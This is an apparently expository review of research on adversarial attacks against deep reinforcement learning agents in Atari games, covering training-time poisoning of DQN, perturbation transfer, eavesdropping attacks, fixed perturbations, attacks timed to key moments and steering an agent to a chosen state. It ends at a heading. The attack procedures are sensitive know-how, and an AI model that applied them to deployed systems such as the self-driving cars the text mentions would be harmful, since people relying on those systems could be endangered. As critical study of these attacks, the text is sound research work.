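The attack exploits the way DQN computes its training targets. The attacked version of DQN keeps an older copy, Q̂, of the network it is training and replaces it with the current weights at regular intervals. After each move, the algorithm adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′), where s′ is the next observation. An attacker who alters s′ changes which action looks best there and therefore changes the training target. To time the attack, the attacker also needs a rough idea of how often the learner replaces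 Q̂.

Before the learner starts, the attacker trains a separate DQN agent on the reversed reward, so that it gains when the player loses a point. This gives an adversarial policy, which names the move most likely to lose from any position. The attacker also sets up a replica of the learner's network with random weights. The attacker then repeats four steps for as long as the learner trains:

1. Record the learner's observation, its action, the reward and the next observation that the game produces.
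2. Look up the adversarial policy's action for that next observation.
3. Compute, on the replica, a small perturbation of the next observation that gives this action the highest Q-value.
4. Train the replica on the altered record and pass the altered observation to the learner.

The learner chooses its next move from the altered observation, so if the perturbation transfers, the learner plays the move that the adversarial policy picked. The learner also stores the altered observation in its replay memory and uses it in later training.

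The attack does not change the reward, however. A learner that plays a losing move still loses the point, and training on that result should lower the Q-value of the same move in similar pictures, which works against the attack. The attack can keep working only if the attacker finds new perturbations as the learner's network changes, so the replica has to train alongside it.

### How well the training-time attack worked

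Behzadan and Munir tested the method on a Python version of Pong, modified to allow for the delays that training caused in the learner's reactions. The learner received four greyscale frames of 80 by 80 pixels, sampled eight times a second, and could move up, move down or stay. Its opponent followed simple hand-written rules. Without an attack, the learner needed about 1.5 million iterations, or 16 hours, to win 51% of the time. After two weeks of training, it won more than 80%.

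They first checked whether a perturbation could change the learner's choice. At regular intervals during training, they took 100 random observations from the replay memory and tried to make the network prefer a randomly chosen action other than its current best one. JSMA, the method that alters a few influential pixels, succeeded every time. FGSM with a fixed limit lost about one percent of its success rate for every 100,000 observations of training. The comparison probably favours JSMA because it normally keeps changing pixels until the output changes.

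To test transfer, they trained a second network of similar architecture on the same replay memory. More than 70% of the perturbations from either method also affected this second network. With 100 observations, chance could move this figure by about nine percentage points in either direction. The test also didn't compare the perturbations with random changes of the same size, which would have shown how many decisions were so close that almost any disturbance would change them.

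Sharing the replay memory makes this an easier test than that of Huang and colleagues, whose agents each gathered their own experience. But it matches the attack, in which the replica trains on the observations that the learner receives. The attacker must therefore see everything the learner sees from the beginning.

In the final experiment, Behzadan and Munir ran the complete attack with JSMA. The attacked learner's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked learner, and it kept losing for the rest of the run. Behzadan and Munir (2017) later wrote in *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* that the two learners' rewards diverged after 12 epochs, or rounds of training.

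The result shows that the attack can stop a DQN agent from learning to win this game. It is weaker evidence that the attacker can choose what the agent learns instead, because the attacker's chosen policy was to lose, and an agent that had learned nothing useful would also lose. Huang and colleagues described the attack as an attempt to stop the agent from learning anything meaningful. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing the attacked agent unaltered frames and counting how often it makes the adversarial policy's move. They could also choose a goal that an untrained agent would rarely reach by accident, such as winning every point from the top half of the screen.

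The baseline agent had also only just learned to play, winning 51% of the time against a simple opponent, so the experiment does not show whether the attack could ruin a strong agent in mid-training.

### Recovery under intermittent attack

In the follow-up, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained DQN agents on Breakout and Pong until their scores were at or near their best, then attacked them as they kept learning. The attacker has the learner's weights at every step, so it uses no substitute network. It perturbs each observation with probability P, using FGSM with a limit of 0.004, about one grey level.

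Agents attacked at P = 0.2 and P = 0.4 got steadily worse, then recovered. At P = 0.8 and P = 1, they did not recover within the experiment. The table lists these outcomes alongside the probability that a training example is clean. Each example contains one observation from before the move and one from after, so if the attacks are independent, the probability that both are clean is (1 − P)².

| P | Examples with two clean observations | Recovered while still under attack? | Score afterwards without an attack |
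|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | yes | almost as high as before |
| 0.4 | 36% | yes | almost as high as before |
| 0.8 | 4% | no | much lower |
| 1 | 0% | no | much lower |

Behzadan and Munir attribute the turning point to the replay memory. When the attack begins, the memory is full of clean observations, and random batches contain too few perturbed ones for the agent to learn from. Once enough perturbed observations accumulate, the agent can adapt. This accounts for the delay before recovery but not for the failure at high P, where perturbed observations accumulate even faster. A shortage of clean observations may explain that failure, though no experiment tested this.

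They also compared agents that explored by occasionally taking a random action with agents that used NoisyNet, which adds random noise to the network's weights. The agents that took random actions lost less of their score before recovering, but the NoisyNet agents began to recover sooner.

When Behzadan and Munir attacked every observation of the finished agents, those trained on perturbed frames scored higher than those trained without them. The test used FGSM with the same perturbation limit as in training, so it does not show how such agents would do against a stronger method such as PGD, which later researchers tried on them.

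Together, the two studies suggest that an attacker must perturb most of the learner's observations to spoil learning. They are hard to compare directly, because the January attack began at the start of training and aimed at a particular action each time, while the follow-up attack began late in training and only pushed the agent away from its best action.

### Why a perturbation for one network fools another

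Transfer suggests that networks with different starting weights learn to depend on largely the same parts of the screen. One explanation, from research on image classifiers, is that the training data contains "non-robust features", patterns that do help predict the right answer but that a tiny change can erase or imitate. Networks trained on the same data learn to use the same patterns, so a change that disturbs one disturbs the others.

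Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looks for evidence of this in Atari agents. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical model of a task such as a game.) The study searches for high-sensitivity directions in the space of images. A direction v is high-sensitivity if adding a small multiple of v to every observation sharply lowers the agent's return, while adding a random change of the same length hardly affects the return.

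A linear policy shows why a single direction can work in many situations. Suppose each action a has a list of weights w_a, and the agent takes the action with the highest score w_a·s in situation s. Now add εw_b to the observation, where b is some bad action. The score of b rises by ε‖w_b‖². The score of any other action rises by ε(w_a·w_b), which Korkmaz assumes to be less than a fraction α < 1 of that amount. If the best action never leads b by more than d, the agent switches to b as soon as

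ε > d / ((1 − α)‖w_b‖²)

The situation s does not appear in this condition, so the same perturbation works in every situation where the lead is below d. A random change of the same length has little effect because, in 28,224 dimensions, it is almost at right angles to every list of weights.

Korkmaz then tested real networks, which are not linear. The agents used Double DQN, a variant of DQN that chooses the best next action with one network and estimates its value with another. Korkmaz took a random observation from one episode, computed the smallest change that would alter the agent's action there, and added a change in the same direction to every observation of a new episode. In another test, Korkmaz computed the direction using an observation from a different game and the agent trained on that game.

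The table gives the damage in each case, averaged over ten episodes. A value of 0 means the agent kept its normal score, and 1 means it did as badly as if it had taken the worst action every time.

| Game | New perturbation for each observation | One direction from the same game | One direction from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.078 |
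| Road Runner | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.027 |
| James Bond | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.038 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.054 |
| Time Pilot | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.045 |

In five of the six games, a single fixed direction did more damage than computing a new perturbation for each observation. In James Bond, for example, the new perturbations pushed the agent towards a different wrong action each time, which did little harm. The fixed direction kept pushing it towards the same action, which did not let it jump far enough to clear the obstacles. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the changed decisions switched to the same action, and the agent got stuck where almost any other action would have freed it. Korkmaz takes such consistent shifts as a sign that the direction matches a feature the network uses to choose that action.

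The figures for directions from another game are the most surprising, but they depend heavily on how Korkmaz computed the direction. The table shows results for a method that favours changes concentrated on fewer pixels. With a method that doesn't, a direction from another game scored 0.022 in Bank Heist, 0.036 in Crazy Climber and 0.017 in Time Pilot, all lower than random noise. It still scored 0.919 in Road Runner and 0.966 in Pong.

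The noise comparison is incomplete for the same reason. Random noise of the same total length spreads over the whole screen, so it changes each pixel only slightly. A concentrated perturbation makes large changes in a few places, and such changes might also do damage in random places. Testing the same changes at random positions would show how much of the effect comes from features that the games share.

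Korkmaz also applied directions computed on standard agents to agents trained to resist small perturbations. When both agents had learned the same game, the damage was 0.397 in Road Runner, 0.758 in Bank Heist and 1 in Pong, compared with at most 0.061 for random noise. When the direction came from a different game, the damage was 0.546, 0.241 and 0.659, respectively. Korkmaz concludes that the two kinds of agent have exactly the same high-sensitivity directions.

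Korkmaz's later study, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), suggests that this conclusion is too strong. Korkmaz computed the loss gradient at every observation over ten episodes and found the single direction along which the loss had the largest average squared slope. In agents trained to resist perturbations, this direction was concentrated on different parts of the screen than in standard agents.

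The two findings are compatible if a perturbation can do damage without being in the direction to which the agent is most sensitive. A perturbation made for a standard agent may still hurt a resistant agent that is more sensitive in other directions. The findings still support the claim that the two kinds of agent share some weaknesses, although training changes which ones are worst.

This work explains only part of what Huang and colleagues observed, because all the agents in Korkmaz's comparisons learned Q-values with a version of DQN. Shared features may also explain why perturbations transfer between DQN and A3C, but these experiments did not test that pairing.

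### Attackers who can only watch

The substitute may not need to play the game at all if it only needs a gradient of similar shape. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) tested attackers who cannot use the game themselves and can only eavesdrop on an agent playing it and alter the frames on their way to the agent. The paper's example is a vehicle that sends camera images by radio to a server, which chooses the actions and returns them over a separate channel that may be encrypted.

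They trained a different substitute for each level of access and compared it with a surrogate, a second agent trained in the game itself:

| What the attacker sees | Substitute | What it learns to predict | Strength of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| frames | "psychic" | the next frame | generally weaker than the surrogate's, but about equal in Breakout |
| frames and rewards | "assessor" | the discounted reward still to come | generally needs a larger budget than the surrogate's |
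| frames and actions | "imitator" | the agent's action | about equal to the surrogate's in all four games |

The targets were DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Small amounts of uniform random noise considerably lowered ordinary agents' scores, so a fall in score would not have shown that a perturbation had transferred. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore trained all their targets on noisy frames before attacking them, which makes their evidence for transfer stronger.

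The imitator's success means an attacker does not need their own access to the game. The imitator's architecture was deliberately different from the target's, which partly answers the question the 2017 tests left open. However, the attacker has to watch the target for a long time. Inkawhich and colleagues collected 100,000 decisions at a time, trained on them for 30 passes in batches of 64, and repeated this until they reached 2.5 million training iterations. If one iteration means one batch, the substitute learned from about 5.3 million decisions, or roughly four days of continuous play at fifteen decisions a second.

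The psychic attack requires the least access, and its success is the most surprising. Its network learns only to predict the next frame and has no information about the score or the list of actions. But to predict where the paddle will be, it has to infer the agent's next action from the current frame. Breakout suits this attack because everything on the screen moves predictably. In Pong, the network also has to predict the opponent's paddle, and in Seaquest the fish, and neither gives it much information about the agent's policy.

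The assessor's weakness has a different cause. Inkawhich and colleagues mapped which parts of the Seaquest screen affected each network most, and found that the assessor depended less on the agent's submarine and more on nearby objects that might bring future points. Rewards are also rare and irregular, so the future score is hard to predict from a single observation.

The budgets in these experiments were much larger than the smallest budgets used in 2017. The published Pong example has an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, nearly eight grey levels, and an ℓ2 limit of 2.4. That ℓ2 limit corresponds to an ε of about 0.014 on the scale used by Huang and colleagues. Perturbations of this size can survive rounding to 8 bits, but the results do not show that an eavesdropper could succeed with changes of a quarter of a grey level.

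Inkawhich and colleagues compared one-step perturbations with a method that takes many steps and carries momentum from one to the next, and found no clear benefit from the extra steps. They suggest that repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute. An attacker who works through a substitute may therefore gain little from the stronger methods that help when the attacker has full access to the target.

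An attacker who eavesdrops on frames, actions and rewards can also choose when to attack. For each possible action, one network predicts the next frame, and the assessor estimates how much reward would follow from it. The attacker perturbs the current frame only when these estimates differ widely, because the choice of action then matters most. Over 30,000 time steps, this method did markedly more damage than attacking at random moments, but less than using a surrogate agent to choose the moments in the same way. The surrogate had learned from its own play which decisions lose points.

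## Random noise, reused perturbations and retraining in an A3C Pong agent

An attacker can save effort by disturbing fewer frames or computing fewer perturbations. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tried both on an A3C agent playing Pong. They also compared FGSM with random noise, and retrained the agent under attack to see whether it became more resistant. Their study covers one game, one training algorithm and one attack method. However, Huang and colleagues, working independently at the same time, found A3C agents more resistant than DQN agents, so the A3C agent isn't an especially easy target.

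The agent received a single greyscale frame of 42 by 42 pixels, which is 1,764 numbers, a sixteenth as many as in the usual stack of four larger frames. The attacker only has to change the newest frame, so the objection that FGSM requires write access to the agent's memory doesn't apply here.

### Random noise as a comparison

Kos and Song added random noise to every frame to test whether any disturbance of the picture, not just FGSM, would make the agent fail. They drew each pixel's change uniformly from 0 to β. Noise with β up to 0.02 had little effect, while β of 0.05 or more severely lowered the score. FGSM succeeded at far lower levels, in tests with ε at 0.001 and 0.005.

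This noise is never negative, so it also brightens the picture. With β = 0.05, pixels brighten by an average of 0.025, or about six grey levels, with a standard deviation of only 0.014. The average brightening makes up three quarters of the noise's squared length.

A linear estimate suggests that the brightening could do harm by itself. Suppose the lead of the agent's best action over another action is a weighted sum of the 1,764 pixels, where each weight is either m or −m. FGSM with ε = 0.001 shifts the lead by 1.76m. The random part of the noise typically shifts it by about 0.6m, because most of the contributions cancel. The brightening shifts it by 0.025 times the sum of the weights, which is also 1.76m if that sum is only 4% of what it would be with all the signs equal. The shift from the brightening also has the same sign in every frame, whereas the shift from the random part changes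 from frame to frame.

Noise drawn from −β to β would be a better control because it has the same squared length on average but leaves the average brightness unchanged. Any difference in damage would then come from the brightening. Adding β/2 to every pixel would measure the effect of brightening directly.

Later experiments support the main conclusion. Korkmaz tested random noise with a mean of zero, and it did almost no damage. Tekgul and colleagues found that, at budgets up to 0.01, random noise did not significantly reduce their agents' returns on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, while FGSM did severe damage. The advantage of FGSM over noise is therefore well established, but Kos and Song's agent may have failed at a noise level of 0.05 partly because of the brightening.

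### Reusing a perturbation for ten frames

Kos and Song next tried two attacks with ε = 0.001 that computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame. The first left the nine frames in between unchanged and was not very effective. The second added the same perturbation to those frames too, and was as effective as computing a new one for every frame.

Both attacks compute the same number of gradients, so the difference comes from how many frames they perturb. One wrong move in Pong usually does little harm if nine good ones follow, because the paddle has time to get back into position.

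The reused perturbation still works, which shows that its effect depends little on the exact frame. Over ten frames of Pong, the ball and paddles move but the rest of the screen hardly changes, and the agent often keeps moving in the same direction. Most of the important gradient signs therefore probably stay the same.

A reused perturbation can work even if some of its signs don't match the current gradient. By the same formula as for a substitute network, if the pixels with matching signs carry 80% of the total gradient, the old perturbation is 60% as strong as a fresh one, which may still be enough to make the agent lose most points. A Pong score can't fall below −21, so if both attacks push the agent close to that score, they will look equally effective even though the old perturbation is weaker. A test at smaller ε would reveal the difference.

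### One perturbation for a whole episode

If a perturbation lasts for ten frames, it might last for a whole game. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a team that included Song, designed an attack on this principle. The attacker averages the gradients over the first k frames and adds the same perturbation to every later frame:

η = ε · sign( (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓJ(xᵢ) ), with the sum over the first k frames

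Averaging preserves the parts of the gradient that recur from frame to frame and cancels much of the rest.

When Tekgul and colleagues tested this attack on a DQN agent in Pong, the computation took 5.3 seconds. The attacker would have to pause the game or let the agent make many decisions before the attack could start. They therefore did the computation before the game, using a recorded episode and a copy of the agent's network.

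They also built two attacks that replace the average with a search. The attacker keeps only the recorded observations in which the choice of action matters most, judged by how widely the Q-values differ, and goes through them one by one. If the current perturbation doesn't change the agent's action, the attacker adds the smallest further change that does, then cuts the result back to the budget. The search stops once the perturbation changes the action in 95% of the recorded observations. UAP-S uses a different pattern for each of the four frames in the stack, while UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four, so a frame keeps the right pattern as it moves through the stack.

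The table gives the average returns of undefended DQN agents over ten games with ε = 0.01.

| Attack | When the attacker computes the perturbation | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM | at every decision | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| averaged gradients | early in each game | −20.0 | 2.0 |
| averaged gradients | once, before play | −21.0 | 0.5 |
| UAP-S | once, before play | −21.0 | 2.1 |
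| UAP-O | once, before play | −19.8 | 4.0 |

Nearly every score is close to the minimum, so the table can't show how much weaker an attack becomes when it uses a fixed perturbation. Tekgul and colleagues found FGSM the most effective across all the budgets they tried. UAP-S cut the return by more than half for every algorithm and game once ε reached 0.004.

The loss of strength is easier to see in Space Invaders. In *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin attacked agents trained with DQN and with Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. Perturbations computed separately for each frame reduced the agents to the level of random play with a budget of at most 0.2 grey levels. A constant perturbation, computed from the average gradient over one episode, needed a budget of 1 grey level for Rainbow and about 2 for DQN, at least five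 to ten times as much.

Two surveys describe this trade-off differently. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the constant attack better at degrading the agent's performance, which the results at these budgets contradict. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes fixed perturbations as requiring less computation but being less effective, which fits the experiments better.

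The constant attack in Space Invaders worked under an ℓ2 limit but not under an ℓ∞ limit. A likely reason is that the average gradient is large at a few pixels that matter in most frames and small elsewhere, which favours the ℓ2 attacker.

A longer search and a larger budget overcame this problem. In *CopyCAT* (2019), the same three researchers trained one perturbation, or mask, for each action on 10,000 recorded frames, so that it would make the agent take that action whatever was on the screen. The attacker then picks an action at each step and adds the matching mask to the newest frame. The masks made a DQN agent take the chosen action more than 99% of the time. When the attacker chose masks to imitate a stronger Rainbow agent, the DQN agent reached the Rainbow agent's score. This took an ε of at least 0.04, which is about ten grey levels and forty times the budget in Kos and Song's reuse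 test.

Fixed perturbations might work because game frames look alike, or because the network is sensitive to certain directions of change in almost any image. Tekgul and colleagues compared these explanations using a network that classifies varied photographs. A perturbation from averaged gradients made it misclassify at most 30% of them, while the search method behind UAP-S achieves 78%. Averaging therefore seems to depend on similar images, but a better search can find a perturbation that works on very different ones.

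### Attacking when the agent expects to score

Kos and Song also tested whether an attacker could disturb fewer frames by choosing them well. Their attacker injected a perturbation only when the critic's estimate of future reward exceeded 1.4, aiming to strike when the agent was close to winning a point. This took about 120 injections per episode and was much more effective than injecting at every tenth frame, which took about 125.

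The value estimate may not explain the whole result, because the two attacks also space their injections differently. The estimate probably changes gradually, so the frames above 1.4 are likely to come in runs. Several wrong moves in a row can carry the paddle far from the ball, while an attack on every tenth frame gives the agent nine clean frames to recover. Attacking in runs of the same length at random moments would show how much choosing the moments by the value estimate contributes.

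The value estimate can also be high when the next action doesn't matter. After the agent has hit a winning shot, the estimate should stay high while the ball flies past the opponent, whatever the agent does. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) instead times its attacks for moments when the agent strongly prefers one action to the others.

### Retraining and the maps of chosen actions

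In the retraining experiments, Kos and Song trained the agent on clean frames until it played Pong well. They then continued training with a disturbance on every frame, either random noise (β of 0.05 or 0.1) or FGSM (ε of 0.001 or 0.005). Once the agent played well again, they froze its weights and tested it against FGSM with ε at 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

Retraining with enough noise or perturbation made the agent resistant to some levels of FGSM. Agents retrained with FGSM also resisted perturbations much larger or smaller than those they had trained on, although every test used the same one-step method.

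To see what had changed inside the policy, Kos and Song mapped the agent's choices around a single frame x. They took two directions of length one in the space of images: d₁, the direction of the FGSM perturbation, and d₂, a random direction at right angles to it. Each point (u, v) on the map stands for the image

x + u·d₁ + v·d₂

The original frame is at the centre. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.001 has length 0.001 × 42 = 0.042, so the attacked frame lies 0.042 from the centre along the d₁ axis. Each point's colour shows the agent's most common action in seven samples at that point.

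The original agent's map was broken into many small patches, so a slight change to the picture could change the action. Pong's six joystick actions have only three effects (up, down and stay), so some patches might have reflected a choice between two equivalent actions. Kos and Song redrew the maps with equivalent actions merged, but the maps remained fragmented. Retraining on noise or FGSM perturbations didn't smooth them and seemed to fragment them further.

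Some of the fragmentation may come from the sampling. If two actions have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 throughout a region, the less probable one wins a majority of seven samples about 39% of the time, so the region looks speckled even though the probabilities don't vary. Retraining could increase the speckle just by making the probabilities more even. Colouring each point by the most probable action would remove this effect. The maps also cover only one frame and two of 1,764 dimensions, so they give little idea of how the policy behaves elsewhere.

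Even if the patches are real, the agent could still resist FGSM, because FGSM tests only one point in each frame for a given ε. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retrained agent chooses the right action along the FGSM direction up to ε = 0.002, the wrong one between 0.002 and 0.004, and the right one again beyond that. Tests at 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 would miss the weakness. PGD could find it by taking smaller steps, as well as weaknesses in directions that FGSM doesn't test.

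Kos and Song acknowledge that their retrained agents might still be vulnerable to attacks that use optimisation to find a perturbation, but point out that such attacks are often too slow to use against an agent in play. This slowness protects the agent less if the attacker reuses perturbations. An attacker who needs a new perturbation only every tenth frame has ten times as long to compute it, and one who uses a fixed perturbation can finish the search before the game begins. In Tekgul and colleagues' Pong tests, the UAP-S search against a DQN agent took about 36 seconds before play, and adding the result to each observation took 0.027 milliseconds.

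## Attacking at chosen moments and steering the agent to a chosen state

Kos and Song timed their attacks by the agent's estimate of future reward. Yen-Chen Lin, Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues, from National Tsing Hua University and Nvidia, instead timed theirs by the strength of the agent's preference for one action over another. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they attacked trained DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command, with full access to the agents' weights.

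A classifier labels each photograph separately, and an attacker succeeds with any wrong label. A game-playing agent sees a sequence of frames, and each move it makes changes the frames that follow. Many wrong moves don't reduce the agent's reward, so the attacker's success is measured by how much reward the agent loses. There are 2^L ways to choose which steps to attack in an episode of L steps, and an attacker can wait for the few that matter. An attacker can also induce a series of moves that brings the agent to a particular position. Lin and colleagues built one attack on each of these two ideas.

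### Choosing the frames

Let bₜ be 1 if the attacker perturbs step t and 0 if not, let δₜ be the perturbation, and let Γ be the largest number of steps the attacker may perturb. The attacker who times the perturbations wants to

minimise R(s₁ + b₁δ₁, …, s_L + b_Lδ_L), with b₁ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

where R is the expected return of the episode.

Solving this exactly is infeasible for a real game. Even in an episode of 100 steps, there are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to choose 25 steps to attack, and each choice needs its own perturbations. The attacker can't judge the steps separately either, because one changed move alters every later frame. A perturbation prepared for step 60 may be useless if an attack at step 20 has sent the ball somewhere else.

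Lin and colleagues therefore used a rule of thumb based on the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

The attacker perturbs the frame whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β. The value of c is 0 when all actions are equally probable, and close to 1 when the agent almost always takes one action and almost never another. The choice of action presumably doesn't matter when c is 0 but does when c is close to 1. Raising β reduces the number of attacks, although the attacker can't tell in advance exactly how many there will be.

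A DQN agent has no action probabilities, so they passed its Q-values through the softmax that Huang and colleagues had used, again with a temperature T of 1:

c(s) = ( exp(max Q(s, a) / T) − exp(min Q(s, a) / T) ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / T), with the sum over all actions b

Two frames from a game of Pong illustrate the rule. In frame 25, the ball is far from the agent's paddle, c is below the threshold, and a perturbation does not affect the reward. In frame 84, the ball is close and the agent strongly prefers "up". A perturbation makes the agent move down and miss the ball.

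### Aiming for the least preferred action

FGSM makes the agent's top action less probable but doesn't control which action replaces it. In Pong, the replacement could be another joystick position that also moves the paddle up. Lin and colleagues tried to make the agent choose the action it had ranked last. They used a method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that searches, over many gradient steps, for a small change that makes a chosen action rank first. They stopped the search once every pixel differed from its original value by less than 0.007. This limit is about 1.8 grey levels, seven times the smallest budget of Huang and colleagues.

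The agent's least preferred action is only a proxy for the most harmful one. An A3C agent that has almost stopped taking two actions learns little more about them, so it may rank them in the wrong order. A DQN agent's Q-values estimate the return if the agent plays well after the current move. If the attacker strikes again soon afterwards, a move that looked fairly harmless could lead to disaster.

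An attacker who chooses when to attack can leave alone a move that already leads towards the worst outcome, but timing alone isn't always enough to reach that outcome. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent on a grid where one square is worth +1 and another −1. At one point, the attacker can let the agent move right or make it move down, but the route to the −1 square leads in another direction. The paper assumes an attack that causes a wrong move without choosing which one. Lin and colleagues' attack aims for a particular move but has the same limitation, because at each step the attacker can only choose between the agent's own move and its least preferred one.

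They also compared two kinds of target on Atari games. One attack pushed a DQN agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value, and the other towards the moves of a second agent, which they had trained to lose. Both used ten steps of PGD and the same budget within each game. The table gives average scores over five episodes.

| Game | No attack | Target: worst action by Q-value | Target: move of an agent trained to lose |
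|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402 | 158 | 14 |
| Pong | 20.5 | −19.7 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 509 | 96 | 0 |
| Beam Rider | 2,252 | 150 | 7 |

Steering the agent toward the action with the lowest Q-value removed most of its score in every game, so the lowest Q-value is a good proxy for the most harmful action. The agent still earned some points in Qbert, Space Invaders and Beam Rider, but an attacker that planned how to make the agent lose eliminated most of those points.

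### A quarter of the steps

Lin and colleagues varied β and recorded the agents' scores at each rate of attack. On average, perturbing 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as perturbing all of them. One reason to attack less often is to avoid detection, but if the agent makes fifteen decisions a second, an attacker at this rate still perturbs almost four of them.

The experiment has no control in which the attacker strikes a random 25% of the steps, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the timing. Timing probably helps, since Kos and Song, and later Inkawhich and colleagues, did more damage at chosen moments, though they used different rules to choose them. The comparison with attacking every step may also be flawed. Lin and colleagues describe that attack as FGSM applied to each frame, and if they used FGSM for the comparison, the timed attack also gained from aiming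 at a specific bad action.

An attacker may need to perturb far fewer steps. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) repeated the timed attack on A3C agents and got its full effect by attacking 9% of the steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout. The smallest numbers of attacked steps they report are six in Pong and five in Breakout. Together, these figures imply episodes of about 70 and 110 steps, so each episode is probably a single point or life rather than a whole game.

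*Minimalistic Attacks* used a related timing rule based on the entropy of the action probabilities, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1:

ζ(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s) / log m, with m the number of actions

Low entropy means that the agent is confident, and the attacker acts when ζ falls below a threshold. In Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames reduced a DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. Games averaged 535 frames, so the attacker altered about 1% of them. Attacking 27 frames sharply reduced a PPO agent's score. Breakout is easy to attack this way because the agent has only five lives and loses one each time it misses the ball.

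### When a strong preference means little

The function c measures how firmly the agent prefers an action, which can differ from how much it would lose by taking another. Sun and colleagues compared c with a direct forecast of the damage. In their attack, a network predicts how the game will continue, and the attacker uses it to test every possible sequence of the next few moves. The attacker strikes if any sequence leads to a much worse position than the agent's own moves would. In Pong and Breakout, they judged positions by the distance between ball and paddle and the probability that the ball would get past. Attacking two steps was enough in either game.

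Both measures peaked at similar moments in the two Atari games, but not in TORCS, a racing simulator. There, an A3C agent with seven steering positions had its strongest preferences on a straight stretch of road, where a steering error did little harm. The forecast measure instead peaked on the approach to a bend, where the car was unstable. An attacker using c had to attack about 80 of the 400 steps in an episode to do as much damage as an attacker using the forecast could do in one step. However, the forecast requires someone to define what a bad position is for every new game.

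Sun and colleagues attribute the strong preferences on the straight to the larger rewards available there. A3C's training objective may also contribute, because it includes an entropy term, which Mnih and colleagues gave a weight of 0.01. If training converges and the network is flexible enough, the action probabilities approach a softmax of the expected returns at a temperature of 0.01. With two actions whose expected returns differ by 0.03 points, the agent chooses the better one 95% of the time, so c is about 0.91 even though a mistake loses very little. If the difference is a full point, c is almost exactly 1. The function therefore rises sharply between no stakes and small stakes, but changes little between small stakes and large ones.

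For a DQN agent, the softmax at temperature 1 has the opposite effect, and the same difference of 0.03 gives a c of only 0.015. This needn't matter if the attacker sets β separately for each agent, as long as c puts the frames in the right order. But the scale of the Q-values, which also affects FGSM, can change that order:

| Frame | Q-values of three actions | Loss if the agent takes the worst one | c at T = 1 | c if all Q-values were 100 times larger |
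|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| B | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

At the original scale, an attacker who can strike only once chooses frame A, where the agent has more to lose, but at the larger scale the choice is frame B. This happens because the softmax responds mainly to the gap between the best and worst actions when the differences are small, and to the gap between the best and second-best when they are large.

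*Minimalistic Attacks* had a related problem with its entropy rule. In Pong and Seaquest, the DQN agents' scores stayed fairly stable until the threshold was close to 1. The paper infers that the softmax left few frames below the threshold, so the agents' apparent resistance probably came from the timing rule.

### Steering the agent

The second attack, which Lin and colleagues call "enchanting", is meant to bring the agent to a chosen target state after H steps. They suggest it could be used to make a self-driving car hit a particular obstacle. To work out which moves lead to the target, they trained a network to predict future frames from the current ones and a sequence of actions. The network learned from video of the game, without any information from the agent.

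The attacker then searches for a sequence of actions with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples sequences and shifts the sampling towards the best ones:

1. Draw 2,000 sequences of H actions at random.
2. Predict the final frame of each sequence, and keep the 400 whose final frames are closest to the target.
3. Adjust the sampling probabilities to match the actions in those 400, and draw again.
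4. After five rounds, choose the sequence whose predicted final frame is closest to the target.
5. Perturb the current observation so that the agent takes the first action of this sequence.
6. Wait for the game's next frame and plan again from there.

If 300 of the 400 best sequences start with "left", about three quarters of the next 2,000 will too. This lets the attacker find a good plan in Pong by trying only 10,000 sequences of 40 moves, although the game's six actions allow about 10³¹. Planning again after every move corrects for failed perturbations and wrong predictions.

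For a target 40 steps away, planning the first decision alone requires predicting up to 400,000 frames, but a game running at normal speed leaves about 67 milliseconds between decisions. An attacker would probably have to pause the game or plan much less thoroughly.

When the target was less than 40 steps away, or under 2.7 seconds of play, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the video predictions were less accurate. Better predictions might not fully solve this, because the target is an image of the whole screen, including the enemies, and the attacker controls only the agent. If the enemies move differently the second time, the agent may be unable to reproduce the image.

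### How hard the targets were

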